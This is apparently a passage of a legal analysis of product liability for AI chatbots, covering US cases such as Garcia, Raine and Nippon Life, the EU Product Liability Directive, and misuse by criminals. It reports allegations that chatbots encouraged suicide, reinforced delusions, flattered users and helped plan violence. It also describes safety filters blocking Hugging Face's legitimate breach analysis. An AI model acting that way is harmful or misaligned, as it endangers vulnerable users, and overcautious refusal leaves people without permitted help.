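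The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an important ruling on chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character A.I. is an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14, became deeply attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service rather than a product and that the US Constitution protected its output as speech.

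The *Garcia* court let only part of the product liability claims go ahead. It noted that courts do not generally treat words, images or ideas as products. In an earlier case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and her product claim failed because the harm came from the game's expressive content. A Florida court, however, had accepted that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The *Garcia* court applied the same distinction, treating Character A.I. as a product for claims that arise from defects in the app but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it.

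Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court treated these as complaints about design. She also complained about content, namely what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, but the court said the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

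At this stage, a court has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the court did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. It also left the constitutional question open, saying only that it was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, presents it as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope. Since then, at least one design claim against social networks has succeeded at trial, with a Los Angeles jury finding Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a user.

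The court's distinction between design and expression is difficult to apply to a chatbot. A judge can consider a video game's dialogue separately from its software because writers composed the dialogue in advance. A chatbot instead generates its sentences from its training and standing instructions, which are the developer's design choices, so a lawyer could present the same remark about suicide either as expression or as the output of a badly designed system. *Garcia* may therefore be narrower than the European Law Institute's approach. If EU courts follow the institute, the woman with the AI-written horseradish recipe could base her claim there on the wrong answer itself, whereas in Florida she would probably have to identify a design choice behind it.

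### Nippon Life and the service theory

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case in federal court in Chicago, treats a chatbot as if it were providing a professional service. The facts here are Nippon's allegations, as reported in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. When her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen it, she uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers. She used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

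Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon alleged interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Nippon did not base the suit on a product defect. The unlicensed-practice claim depends on the idea that ChatGPT did a lawyer's work.

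OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. It called ChatGPT a helpful tool that cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon answered that, under ordinary product liability doctrine, OpenAI is responsible for its tool. *Designed to Cross* goes further and argues that the real failure was in the design. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Character Technologies called its app a service to avoid product liability, while OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool to avoid liability for a professional service. The companies are in different courts, and each argument may be sound in its own case. But if courts accepted both, neither body of law might cover chatbots.

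### Two attempts to settle the question by statute

Legislators could end the uncertainty by declaring AI a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would do this at the federal level. It was still pending in June 2026, when the European Law Institute wrote in its analysis that it was unclear whether any such federal bill would become law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill for state legislatures from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it. It would make every "frontier AI model" a product, even if the developer delivers it as a service. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption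 of critical infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. A model designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a restricted setting does not qualify.

The bill would also treat a model's harmful outputs as its product, whether or not anyone foresaw them. This would largely remove the distinction between design and expression that *Garcia* depends on, although a state law cannot override any constitutional protection for speech. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and thereby caused the harm. The law would apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, whenever the developer released the model, so it would avoid the EU's problem of sorting old products from new ones.

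However, the bill leaves it to each state's existing product liability law to determine which kinds of harm claimants can recover for. A claimant could therefore prove that a model was a product and still have no compensable loss.

### Which losses count

Article 5 of the Product Liability Directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, so a company cannot claim for its own loss. An insurer that has paid an injured person may take over that person's claim. But Nippon wants to recover its own legal costs, so it would have no case under the directive however badly ChatGPT was designed.

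Article 6 lists the damage that counts, starting with death and personal injury. According to the recitals, psychological harm qualifies only if a doctor certifies it, it affects the person's general state of health, and it is serious enough that it could require treatment. Severe depression after months of cruel messages from a companion chatbot could qualify, but ordinary anxiety or loneliness would not. The European Law Institute notes that this may be narrower than the general concept of damage in some national laws.

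Damage to property also counts, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes, as with a machine used only in a workshop. A laptop used for both work and games is covered. The claimant also cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself.

The rule on data is stricter, because the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only if nobody uses that data professionally. If an AI agent wipes a freelance photographer's laptop, she could claim for lost holiday pictures but not for pictures she also sells. If she can restore her files from a backup at no cost, she may have no financial loss to claim. If the agent publishes her private files, the directive doesn't cover it, because disclosure is neither destruction nor corruption.

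A claimant who has suffered damage on the list can recover the financial losses that result from it, such as medical bills and lost income. She can also recover for pain and suffering if national law allows it. The directive excludes *pure* economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from such damage. For example, a man who misses three months' work because a chatbot's medical advice made him ill could claim his lost wages, but he could not claim the same amount if he lost it on a bad investment the chatbot recommended.

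The recitals also exclude privacy infringements and discrimination that cause no listed damage. The institute adds that harm from manipulation or from exploiting someone's vulnerabilities will often fall outside Article 6, as do lost opportunities in life. Member states can't add to the list under the directive, because it sets a uniform level of protection. Other laws still apply, so a victim of discrimination or a data leak may have a claim under anti-discrimination or data protection law, and someone who loses money may be able to sue for breach of contract or negligence. National negligence rules vary, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

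There are good reasons for these limits. A manufacturer's duty under the directive concerns safety, not usefulness, and if every bad answer that cost somebody money gave rise to strict liability, a provider could owe compensation to millions of people for ordinary mistakes. Still, the limits affect general-purpose AI much more than chargers. A faulty charger typically burns or shocks somebody, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text, and harmful text more often makes people lose money, privacy or an opportunity than injures them physically.

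American law has a similar limit, called the economic-loss rule. In most states, a claimant generally can't use product liability to recover a financial loss unless someone was injured or property other than the product was damaged. Courts leave purely financial losses mainly to contract law, with exceptions that vary by state. Unlike the EU directive, American law lets companies sue for damage to their property. The economic-loss rule may help explain why Nippon relied on interference with a contract, a claim that protects financial interests directly.

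The table applies the EU tests to five examples, assuming that the new directive governs each product and that the courts accept the European Law Institute's view of what counts as a product.

| Harm | Is there a product? | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot encourages a lonely man to attempt suicide, and he is severely injured | Yes, he is the chatbot's user | Yes, personal injury |
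| A social network displays another user's mistaken remedy, which injures a reader's skin | No, the network only displays information | Yes, personal injury |
| An AI agent wipes a photographer's holiday pictures and client files, and she has no backup | Probably, though an agent strains the test of who is using it | Only for the holiday pictures |
| A recruitment tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman | Yes, its developer supplies it for employers to use | No, discrimination and a lost opportunity are not on the list |
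| A chatbot encourages someone to reopen a settled claim, and the insurer has to pay lawyers | Yes, the person reopening the claim is its user | No, the claimant is a company and its loss is purely financial |

If the rejected applicant became clinically depressed, her loss would be of a kind that product liability covers, but she would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect, rather than the months of unemployment that followed, made her ill.

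## How a court decides whether a model is defective

Suppose a father asks a general-purpose assistant how much liquid painkiller to give his toddler, and the answer is ten times the correct dose. He gives that dose, and the child suffers liver damage. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the assistant is probably a product and liver damage is a personal injury, but the child can claim only if the assistant was defective.

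An engineer can check a charger for a defect by measuring the gap between two circuits and comparing it with a published standard. No such standard exists for a model's answers to anything users might type, so a court would have to use the general tests of defect. The EU has one test, and American states use several.

### What the public may expect

Under Article 7 of the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and depends on what the public at large may expect, so this father's complete trust in the assistant makes no difference, and neither would another user's distrust. The court must also consider the needs of the product's intended users. A homework helper for children therefore has to be safer than the same model sold to programmers.

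The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an assistant isn't defective because it writes dull letters. Products whose purpose is to prevent damage are an exception. If a school buys software to detect signs of self-harm in pupils' messages and the software misses them, that failure counts towards a finding of defect.

Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use. In conformity assessment, a provider can keep a use out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding it from the assistant's stated purpose. Excluding medical questions that way wouldn't be enough in court, because any provider can foresee that parents will ask them. Foreseeability is a difficult test for a general-purpose assistant because nearly every use is foreseeable, and people may expect a different level of safety in each. They can expect a pharmacist's dosing program to be right almost every time. It is less clear what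 they can expect of an assistant that also writes poems, though a court should be stricter if the provider has advertised it as a source of health advice.

The European Law Institute observes that defects are the exception in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. The directive doesn't require absolute safety, so the child's injury alone doesn't prove a defect. Nor is last year's assistant defective merely because this year's makes fewer mistakes. National courts will have to set the threshold while the technology is changing quickly. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 7 but won't apply it to the facts of a case, so a French court and a Polish court could disagree about the same model.

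Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. According to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. But a court must also consider the product's labelling and instructions, and the institute doesn't regard the role of warnings as fully resolved. A sensible test would be whether the warning helps the user avoid the danger. "Keep away from curtains" on a heater does this. A notice that any answer may be wrong doesn't help the father identify the wrong one, and if he has to look up every dose elsewhere, the assistant is of little use to him.

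### One bad answer in a million

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million exchanges. At a billion exchanges a day, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily, and it is not obvious whether that makes it defective.

If one glass bottle in a million has a hairline crack and explodes, that bottle is defective and the other 999,999 are not, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by pointing out how rare the crack is. But the father used the same model as everybody else. Assistants typically choose their words partly at random, so he might have got the right dose if he had asked again. Because there is no bad copy to separate from the good ones, a court that finds a defect is judging the model as a whole.

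If one bad answer were always enough, providers would have to pay for every dangerous mistake. That may be good policy, but the directive doesn't require absolute safety. The failure rate therefore has to matter, and the parties will argue about which rate to use. If one exchange in a million produces a dangerous answer, and all of those answers fall within the one exchange in 10,000 that concerns a child's medicine, then the failure rate for parents who ask about doses is one in 100, which no parent would accept. The provider will want the court to consider a broad category of questions, and the claimant will want a narrow one. The narrowest possible category would contain only the father's exact question that evening, and its failure rate would be 100%.

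EU law already allows courts to reason from failure rates across a group of products. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could be defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the individual device was faulty. That reasoning suits a model whose copies all carry the same risk. But pacemakers are already grouped by production series, and nobody has sorted questions to a chatbot into similar groups.

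For some outputs, a court may not need to know how often the model produces them. Hardly anyone would expect the public to tolerate a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user to kill himself, however rarely it happens. A wrong dose, a missed tumour or a mistake about which mushrooms are edible is harder to judge, because doctors and reference books get these wrong too.

### Expectations and alternatives in American law

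SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for applying product liability to social media, sets out California's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects. Under the risk-benefit test, called risk-utility elsewhere, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was available, feasible and affordable.

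It is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects from an assistant that surgeons, novelists and ten-year-olds all use. Expectations can also fall as people learn that chatbots make things up, so a poor reputation could make a provider harder to sue. The EU test is somewhat better protected against this because it depends on what people are *entitled* to expect, and a court can hold that they are entitled to more than they have come to expect.

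The risk-utility test gives a court more guidance. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about children's medicine doses, and 10,000 of its answers are dangerous. The claimant might propose that it refuse all such questions. That would prevent the 10,000 dangerous answers, but if 2% of the parents it turned away then guessed a dangerous dose, 20,000 children would be at risk instead. A better proposal is a separate program that checks each dose against a published table and blocks the answer if they don't match. If that program blocked 9,000 of the dangerous answers and 5,000 good ones, and didn't cost too much, most courts would probably consider the design defective without it.

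The checking program makes a good alternative design because it doesn't change the rest of the assistant. But retraining the model to correct one answer may alter thousands of others, because the same parameters produce its answers about medicine, tax and poetry. A model trained to be more cautious about doses might also refuse to help a nurse in an emergency. To show that the retrained model was a reasonable alternative, the claimant's expert would have to show that it was safer overall, and would probably need to build and test it first. Few injured people could pay for that, though the provider may have run similar experiments itself.

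Claimants have a reason to target the features surrounding the model, such as filters, age checks, warnings and limits on long conversations, because these are easier to change one at a time. The most dangerous faults may still lie elsewhere.

In the EU, unlike in most American states, it is disputed whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and it will remain so until the Court of Justice rules. The European Law Institute notes that Article 7 can be read as not requiring an alternative design. On that reading, the claimant has to show only that the risk exists and that people can reasonably expect the product not to pose it. She need not examine the code or compare it with a "correct" version, which helps claimants when the relevant part of the product is billions of numbers that nobody can read.

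### Help for claimants in the EU

The new directive makes several other parts of the father's case easier, including the question of when the defect arose. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under Article 11, it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. An assistant's provider is therefore liable if the dosing error appeared in an update the week before. It is also liable if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety, so it can't avoid liability by leaving a known error in place. If the assistant became dangerous because it went on learning after release, the provider can't use that as a defence, since it designed the assistant to learn.

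One defence in Article 11 may still help providers, who are not liable if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when the product was released or while it was under their control. A provider might succeed with this defence if the failure is of an entirely new kind. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have known that language models give wrong doses. Once researchers publish a fault, a provider that still controls the assistant can hardly claim that the fault is undiscoverable.

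The father has his chat history and the hospital's records, but the provider holds the test results, complaints and details of which version answered him. Under Article 9, once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, rather than as, for example, several million lines of logs. The provider may also ask for evidence from the family.

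Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds presumptions, all of which the provider can rebut. A court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The provider fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

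The presumption about safety requirements is of limited help because few such requirements cover an assistant outside the AI Act's high-risk class, and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. An obvious malfunction is easier to recognise in a car that brakes for no reason than in a fluent paragraph with one wrong number. The institute says a court first needs some idea of what the product should never do.

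The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure, in particular because the technology is complex. The same applies to causation.

These rules help claimants prove facts, but they help much less when both sides agree on the facts. If both accept that the assistant gets one dose in 5,000 wrong, the court still has to decide whether people must tolerate that error rate, and it can't settle that from any document on the provider's computers.

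### Harm through the victim's own decision

The father gave the toddler the painkiller after reading the assistant's answer. A charger can shock its owner directly, but a chatbot's text usually injures someone only after a person acts on it. The institute calls such risks "intermediated". Its example is a user who takes his life after an AI system suggests it, perhaps while people around him are also bullying him.

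The directive requires a causal link between defect and damage but doesn't define what counts as one. The Court of Justice lets member states apply their own tests, such as whether the harm was foreseeable or direct enough, as long as those tests don't undermine the directive's effectiveness. National law therefore still determines whether a person's free decision breaks the link, so two people injured in the same way by the same chatbot could get different results in different countries.

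The presumption that a typical kind of damage came from the defect may help to show that the defect caused the overdose, since an overdose is what one would expect after somebody reads a tenfold dose. It is less certain that the presumption can settle the legal question of whether the provider should be liable for what the reader then did. The institute cites a principle from an earlier study that treats people's foreseeable reactions to software, including their tendency to trust a machine too readily, as part of how the software operates. If national courts adopted that principle, the father's decision would not normally break the causal link between the defect and the overdose, since providers offer assistants so that people will act on the answers.

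Article 13 deals separately with fault. If the father had swallowed the overdose himself, a court could reduce his compensation, or refuse it, because he ignored the dose printed on the bottle. But the child is the injured person, and the father is arguably a third party, whose conduct doesn't reduce the provider's liability under the directive. (The same rule applies to criminals who misuse a model, although there it may be much harder to show that the model was defective in the first place.)

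### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises most of these problems. Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide, and his parents allege that ChatGPT coached him towards it. A San Francisco judge has joined their case with others against OpenAI for pre-trial work, making 13 in total according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

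The parents' complaint concentrates on how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. It alleges that ChatGPT remembered personal details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy and tended to agree with whatever their son, Adam, felt, and that OpenAI failed to make it end conversations about self-harm. Under this theory, the messages ChatGPT wrote to Adam are evidence of what the design does over months of use. If the parents had built their case on the worst of those messages, OpenAI might have replied that they were a few bad answers among billions, or that the US Constitution protected them as speech.

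Some of these features would be easier to change than others. OpenAI could switch off memory for teenagers, or add a separate program that detects talk of suicide and directs the user to a crisis line. Both are credible alternative designs. The model's tendency to agree with users would be harder to change, because it comes largely from training and affects every conversation. Even the simple remedies have drawbacks that a jury would have to weigh. For example, a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

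The parties will also dispute causation. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued, among other things, that Adam misused ChatGPT. His parents will have to persuade a jury that the design contributed substantially to his death, although he died by suicide and other things in his life may also have played a part.

The case is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the current judge, Ethan Schulman, was appointing lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). So *Raine* shows how to frame a claim against a general-purpose model, but not yet whether such a claim can win.

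### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A similarly framed claim has won against social networks. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, saying that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her anxiety and depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed features that encourage compulsive use rather than any one post or video. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists these features as endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, and recommendations chosen to hold the user's attention. Meta answered that the content had harmed her, and that a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused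 to end the case on that ground, because a feature that led K.G.M. to harmful content might also have harmed her in its own right. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling and autoplay did so, and an expert was prepared to say that such features can cause injuries like hers. The judge left it to the jury to decide what had caused K.G.M.'s injuries.

The ruling also shows how a claim about warnings works. The companies argued that K.G.M. could not show that a warning would have made a difference, and Meta noted that she had never read Instagram's terms of service. But her expert meant large, prominent warnings, and her mother, who later learned of the dangers from a television programme, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known of them.

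On 25 March 2026 the jury found for K.G.M. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to all seven questions. They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and that it failed to warn adequately. They also found that both the negligence and the failure to warn adequately were substantial factors in her harm, though a substantial factor need not be the only cause. They also found YouTube negligent. The jury awarded $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, YouTube's owner, the Daily Journal reports. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages.

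The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeals still seem to be undecided. A higher court could overturn the verdict if it takes a broader view of Section 230. That defence should be less useful to a chatbot provider, because a chatbot generates its own text, but the provider could still make the constitutional argument about speech.

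K.G.M. won in negligence, but no jury considered whether Instagram or YouTube was a defective product, because the judge had dismissed her product liability claims early on. SCOCAblog reports that the judge saw the platforms as services and thought neither of California's tests for a defective design would work, because everyone uses social media differently. The judge compared applying product law to forcing a "four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole. SCOCAblog disagrees, because a feature such as autoplay is the same for every user even if the videos are not. Other California courts have been more willing to treat such apps or their features as products, and the judge in *Raine* may side with them.

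The difference matters because a claimant in negligence has to prove that the company was careless. K.G.M.'s lawyers proved this after years of litigation and a five-week trial. But a judge who applies negligence doesn't need to decide what a product is. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that such general principles can deal with AI, and that special statutes tend to become outdated and favour large companies. The verdict gives him some support, at least for injuries like K.G.M.'s.

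### What the successful claims have in common

Each of the two cases involves one young person, an injury that doctors recognise, and features the company could change without shutting down the service. The toddler's case is similar if a dose-checking program is available. In each case, the claimant can describe what happened to one person and what the company should have done instead.

Claims become much weaker when one of these elements is missing. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google and other platforms over children's mental health. The districts sued much the same platforms as K.G.M., but the children's injuries affected them only indirectly. When a model slightly raises a risk for millions of people, it may be impossible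 to identify whom it harmed, and a claimant would have only statistics to connect her loss to the model.

### Defect as malfunction

One proposal in American legal scholarship would define a defect as a malfunction, meaning that the product performed more dangerously than consumers expect. The father would then have less need to identify a feature that the company could have changed, because he could rely on what the assistant did without having to propose a better design.

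The proposal also responds to a problem with safety measures. The *Restatement (Third)* treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what its manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag is intended to inflate under particular physical conditions, so if it follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers often state their aim as an outcome, such as "filter harmful content". Any harmful content that gets through then counts as a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable however good the filter is. A competitor that never set out to filter content would not face this liability, so the rule would punish companies for trying to make their models safer.

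The objection holds for that definition of malfunction. It is weaker against the risk-utility test, because a court can find a design defective for lacking a filter. It is also weak against the EU test, because people may expect reasonable safety from a chatbot whether or not its developer announced a safety goal.

Under the proposal, a filter that sometimes fails would not be defective if properly warned consumers expected such failures. Developers could then improve their filters without promising perfection. But a court would again have to work out what people expect from a product that answers any question, and providers could lower those expectations by adding warnings. EU lawmakers wrote the directive to prevent that. An American court that adopted the proposal would have to distinguish a warning that tells the father how to check a dose from one that merely tells him not to rely on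 the answer.

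## Misuse by users and harmful acts by AI agents

The father in the painkiller example used his assistant as its provider intended, but other users set out to do harm. Suppose an extortionist uses a coding assistant to break into a retired man's home computer, and wipes his family photographs when he refuses to pay. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of private data, the assistant counts as a product, and the man is a natural person. To claim against the provider, the man must still show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused his loss, and the provider will blame the extortionist on both points.

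### Which misuse a provider must expect

Manufacturers can't assume that people will follow the instructions. The directive's recitals count misuse as reasonably foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Their examples are misuse by children and by machine operators whose attention wanders. The maker of a meat slicer should therefore expect a tired worker to reach too close to the blade, and should fit a guard.

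The extortionist was neither tired nor a child, and a court could easily decide that his conduct was unreasonable in any circumstances. The directive does cover some deliberate wrongdoing, because courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. But those requirements protect a product against attack, such as a hacker trying to take over a heating system. The extortionist used the assistant as a tool to attack the man's computer, and the directive gives no example of that.

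The foreseeability test is also hard to apply to providers of general-purpose models. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them will attempt extortion, fraud, stalking, forgery and most other crimes that involve planning or writing. If that general knowledge is enough, the test excludes no misuse, but if claimants must show that the provider could have foreseen the particular extortionist and his method, hardly any will succeed. American courts usually require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable. That rule works for a ladder, which can hurt people in perhaps a dozen ways, but the list for a general-purpose model would be far longer.

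A provider's position changes if it knows something about the particular user. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused student on the time, place and weapon, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. One victim's widow is suing OpenAI, which has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

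One complaint by families suing OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges that the company's automated system flagged the attacker's account for gun violence months beforehand and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Managers allegedly closed the account instead, then failed to act when she opened another. If that is true, OpenAI could foresee violence by this user. But the complaint is then mostly about how people at OpenAI handled a warning, which fits a negligence claim more naturally than a claim that ChatGPT was defective.

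### When a criminal breaks the chain of causation

Even if the assistant was defective, a court may hold that the extortionist alone caused the man's loss. In American law, a later event can be a "superseding cause", which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a deliberate crime normally has this effect, unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime, or the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who hangs the master key in the lobby can't escape liability by blaming the burglar who uses it.

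By the same reasoning, a provider that should have guarded against extortion can't escape liability by blaming the extortionist. Whether the extortionist's act breaks the chain of causation therefore depends largely on whether the provider's safeguards were good enough, as does whether the product is defective. In the EU, the extortionist's part in the damage doesn't reduce the provider's liability, but the victim must first prove a defect and a causal link.

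Some claimants allege that ChatGPT helped to give the wrongdoer a motive. Watwe reports in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* that the claimant in a stalking case filed in California in April 2026 pleads design defect and failure to warn, among other claims. In a more recent suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. If a chatbot strengthened the motive, the crime looks less like an independent decision, and the provider will find it harder to argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. A federal judge has let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but Courthouse News reports that he was deciding whether it should give way to a parallel case in state court.

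### Abilities that serve attackers and defenders

In American courts that weigh a design's risks against its benefits, the retired man would do best to propose a safer design. That is difficult because the extortionist exploited the assistant's ability to find flaws in software, and removing that ability would also make the model useless to security staff, who use it to find and repair flaws.

A filter can block dangerous requests while leaving the ability in the model, but it can't easily identify who is asking. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use leading AI models to analyse a break-in to its systems. The models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved attack code, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Staff had to switch to an open-weight model they ran themselves.

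Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day about software flaws, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's would stop 900 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 55 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Whether the filter is reasonable depends on how much damage the 900 requests would have done and how many flaws defenders leave unrepaired because their requests were blocked.

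The provider can improve the ratio by checking who is asking. If verified security professionals send 80% of the legitimate requests, and the filter lets all of those through, it blocks only about 10,000 legitimate requests. After the break-in, OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access through its "trusted access program". Vetting is therefore a plausible alternative design, though criminals can steal a professional's login, and a volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify.

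### Weak safeguards as a design choice

Providers choose their filters, refusals and account checks, and a court can compare those choices with the alternatives that were available. A claimant doesn't need to show a design that would stop every criminal. According to PBS, the widow in the Florida case, for example, says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm.

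Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that refusing questions about guns or past shootings would make ChatGPT less useful, and that a motivated criminal would look elsewhere. This is a good objection to banning whole topics, but a weaker one to a system that intervenes when a series of questions suggests a plan. Such a system would, however, have to monitor everyone's conversations and would sometimes report innocent users, such as crime novelists.

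The stalking claimant makes a narrower request, that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. ChatGPT could still explain what paranoia is. Some users would lose out, such as a daughter trying to make sense of her father's behaviour, but a court could reasonably find the restriction justified despite that loss.

The strength of a design defect claim also depends on how much effort the criminal needed to get the assistant's help. The retired man has a strong claim if the extortionist openly asked for help breaking into a named person's computer and the assistant helped when its main rivals would have refused. But if the extortionist spent a week disguising the job as dozens of innocent programming questions, the man will struggle to describe a safeguard that would have caught the scheme.

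### How much the model adds

OpenAI also disputes causation in the Florida case. Its spokesman said ChatGPT gave factual responses that anyone could find in public sources. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defect, so a court needs to know how much more a wrongdoer can achieve with a model than with a search engine.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Four people with AI (5.2%) and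 five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group generally got further through the steps and had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though most of the differences in success rates were small. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

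A court could convert such a figure into a probability. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by *R*, and nobody does worse for having it. Out of every *R* people who succeed with the model, one would have succeeded anyway and *R* − 1 would not. The probability that the model made the difference in a given case is therefore:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

When *R* is 1.4, the probability of causation is about 29%. American civil claimants usually have to show that causation is more likely than not, which requires an *R* above 2. At the top of the researchers' range, 2.6, the probability would be about 62%.

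These numbers are only illustrative, because the trial covered one kind of work and used models that are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. A provider could fairly cite the trial in a dispute about a novice who used a chatbot in mid-2025, but it would be poor evidence about a trained biologist, or about anyone using the much more capable models of late 2026.

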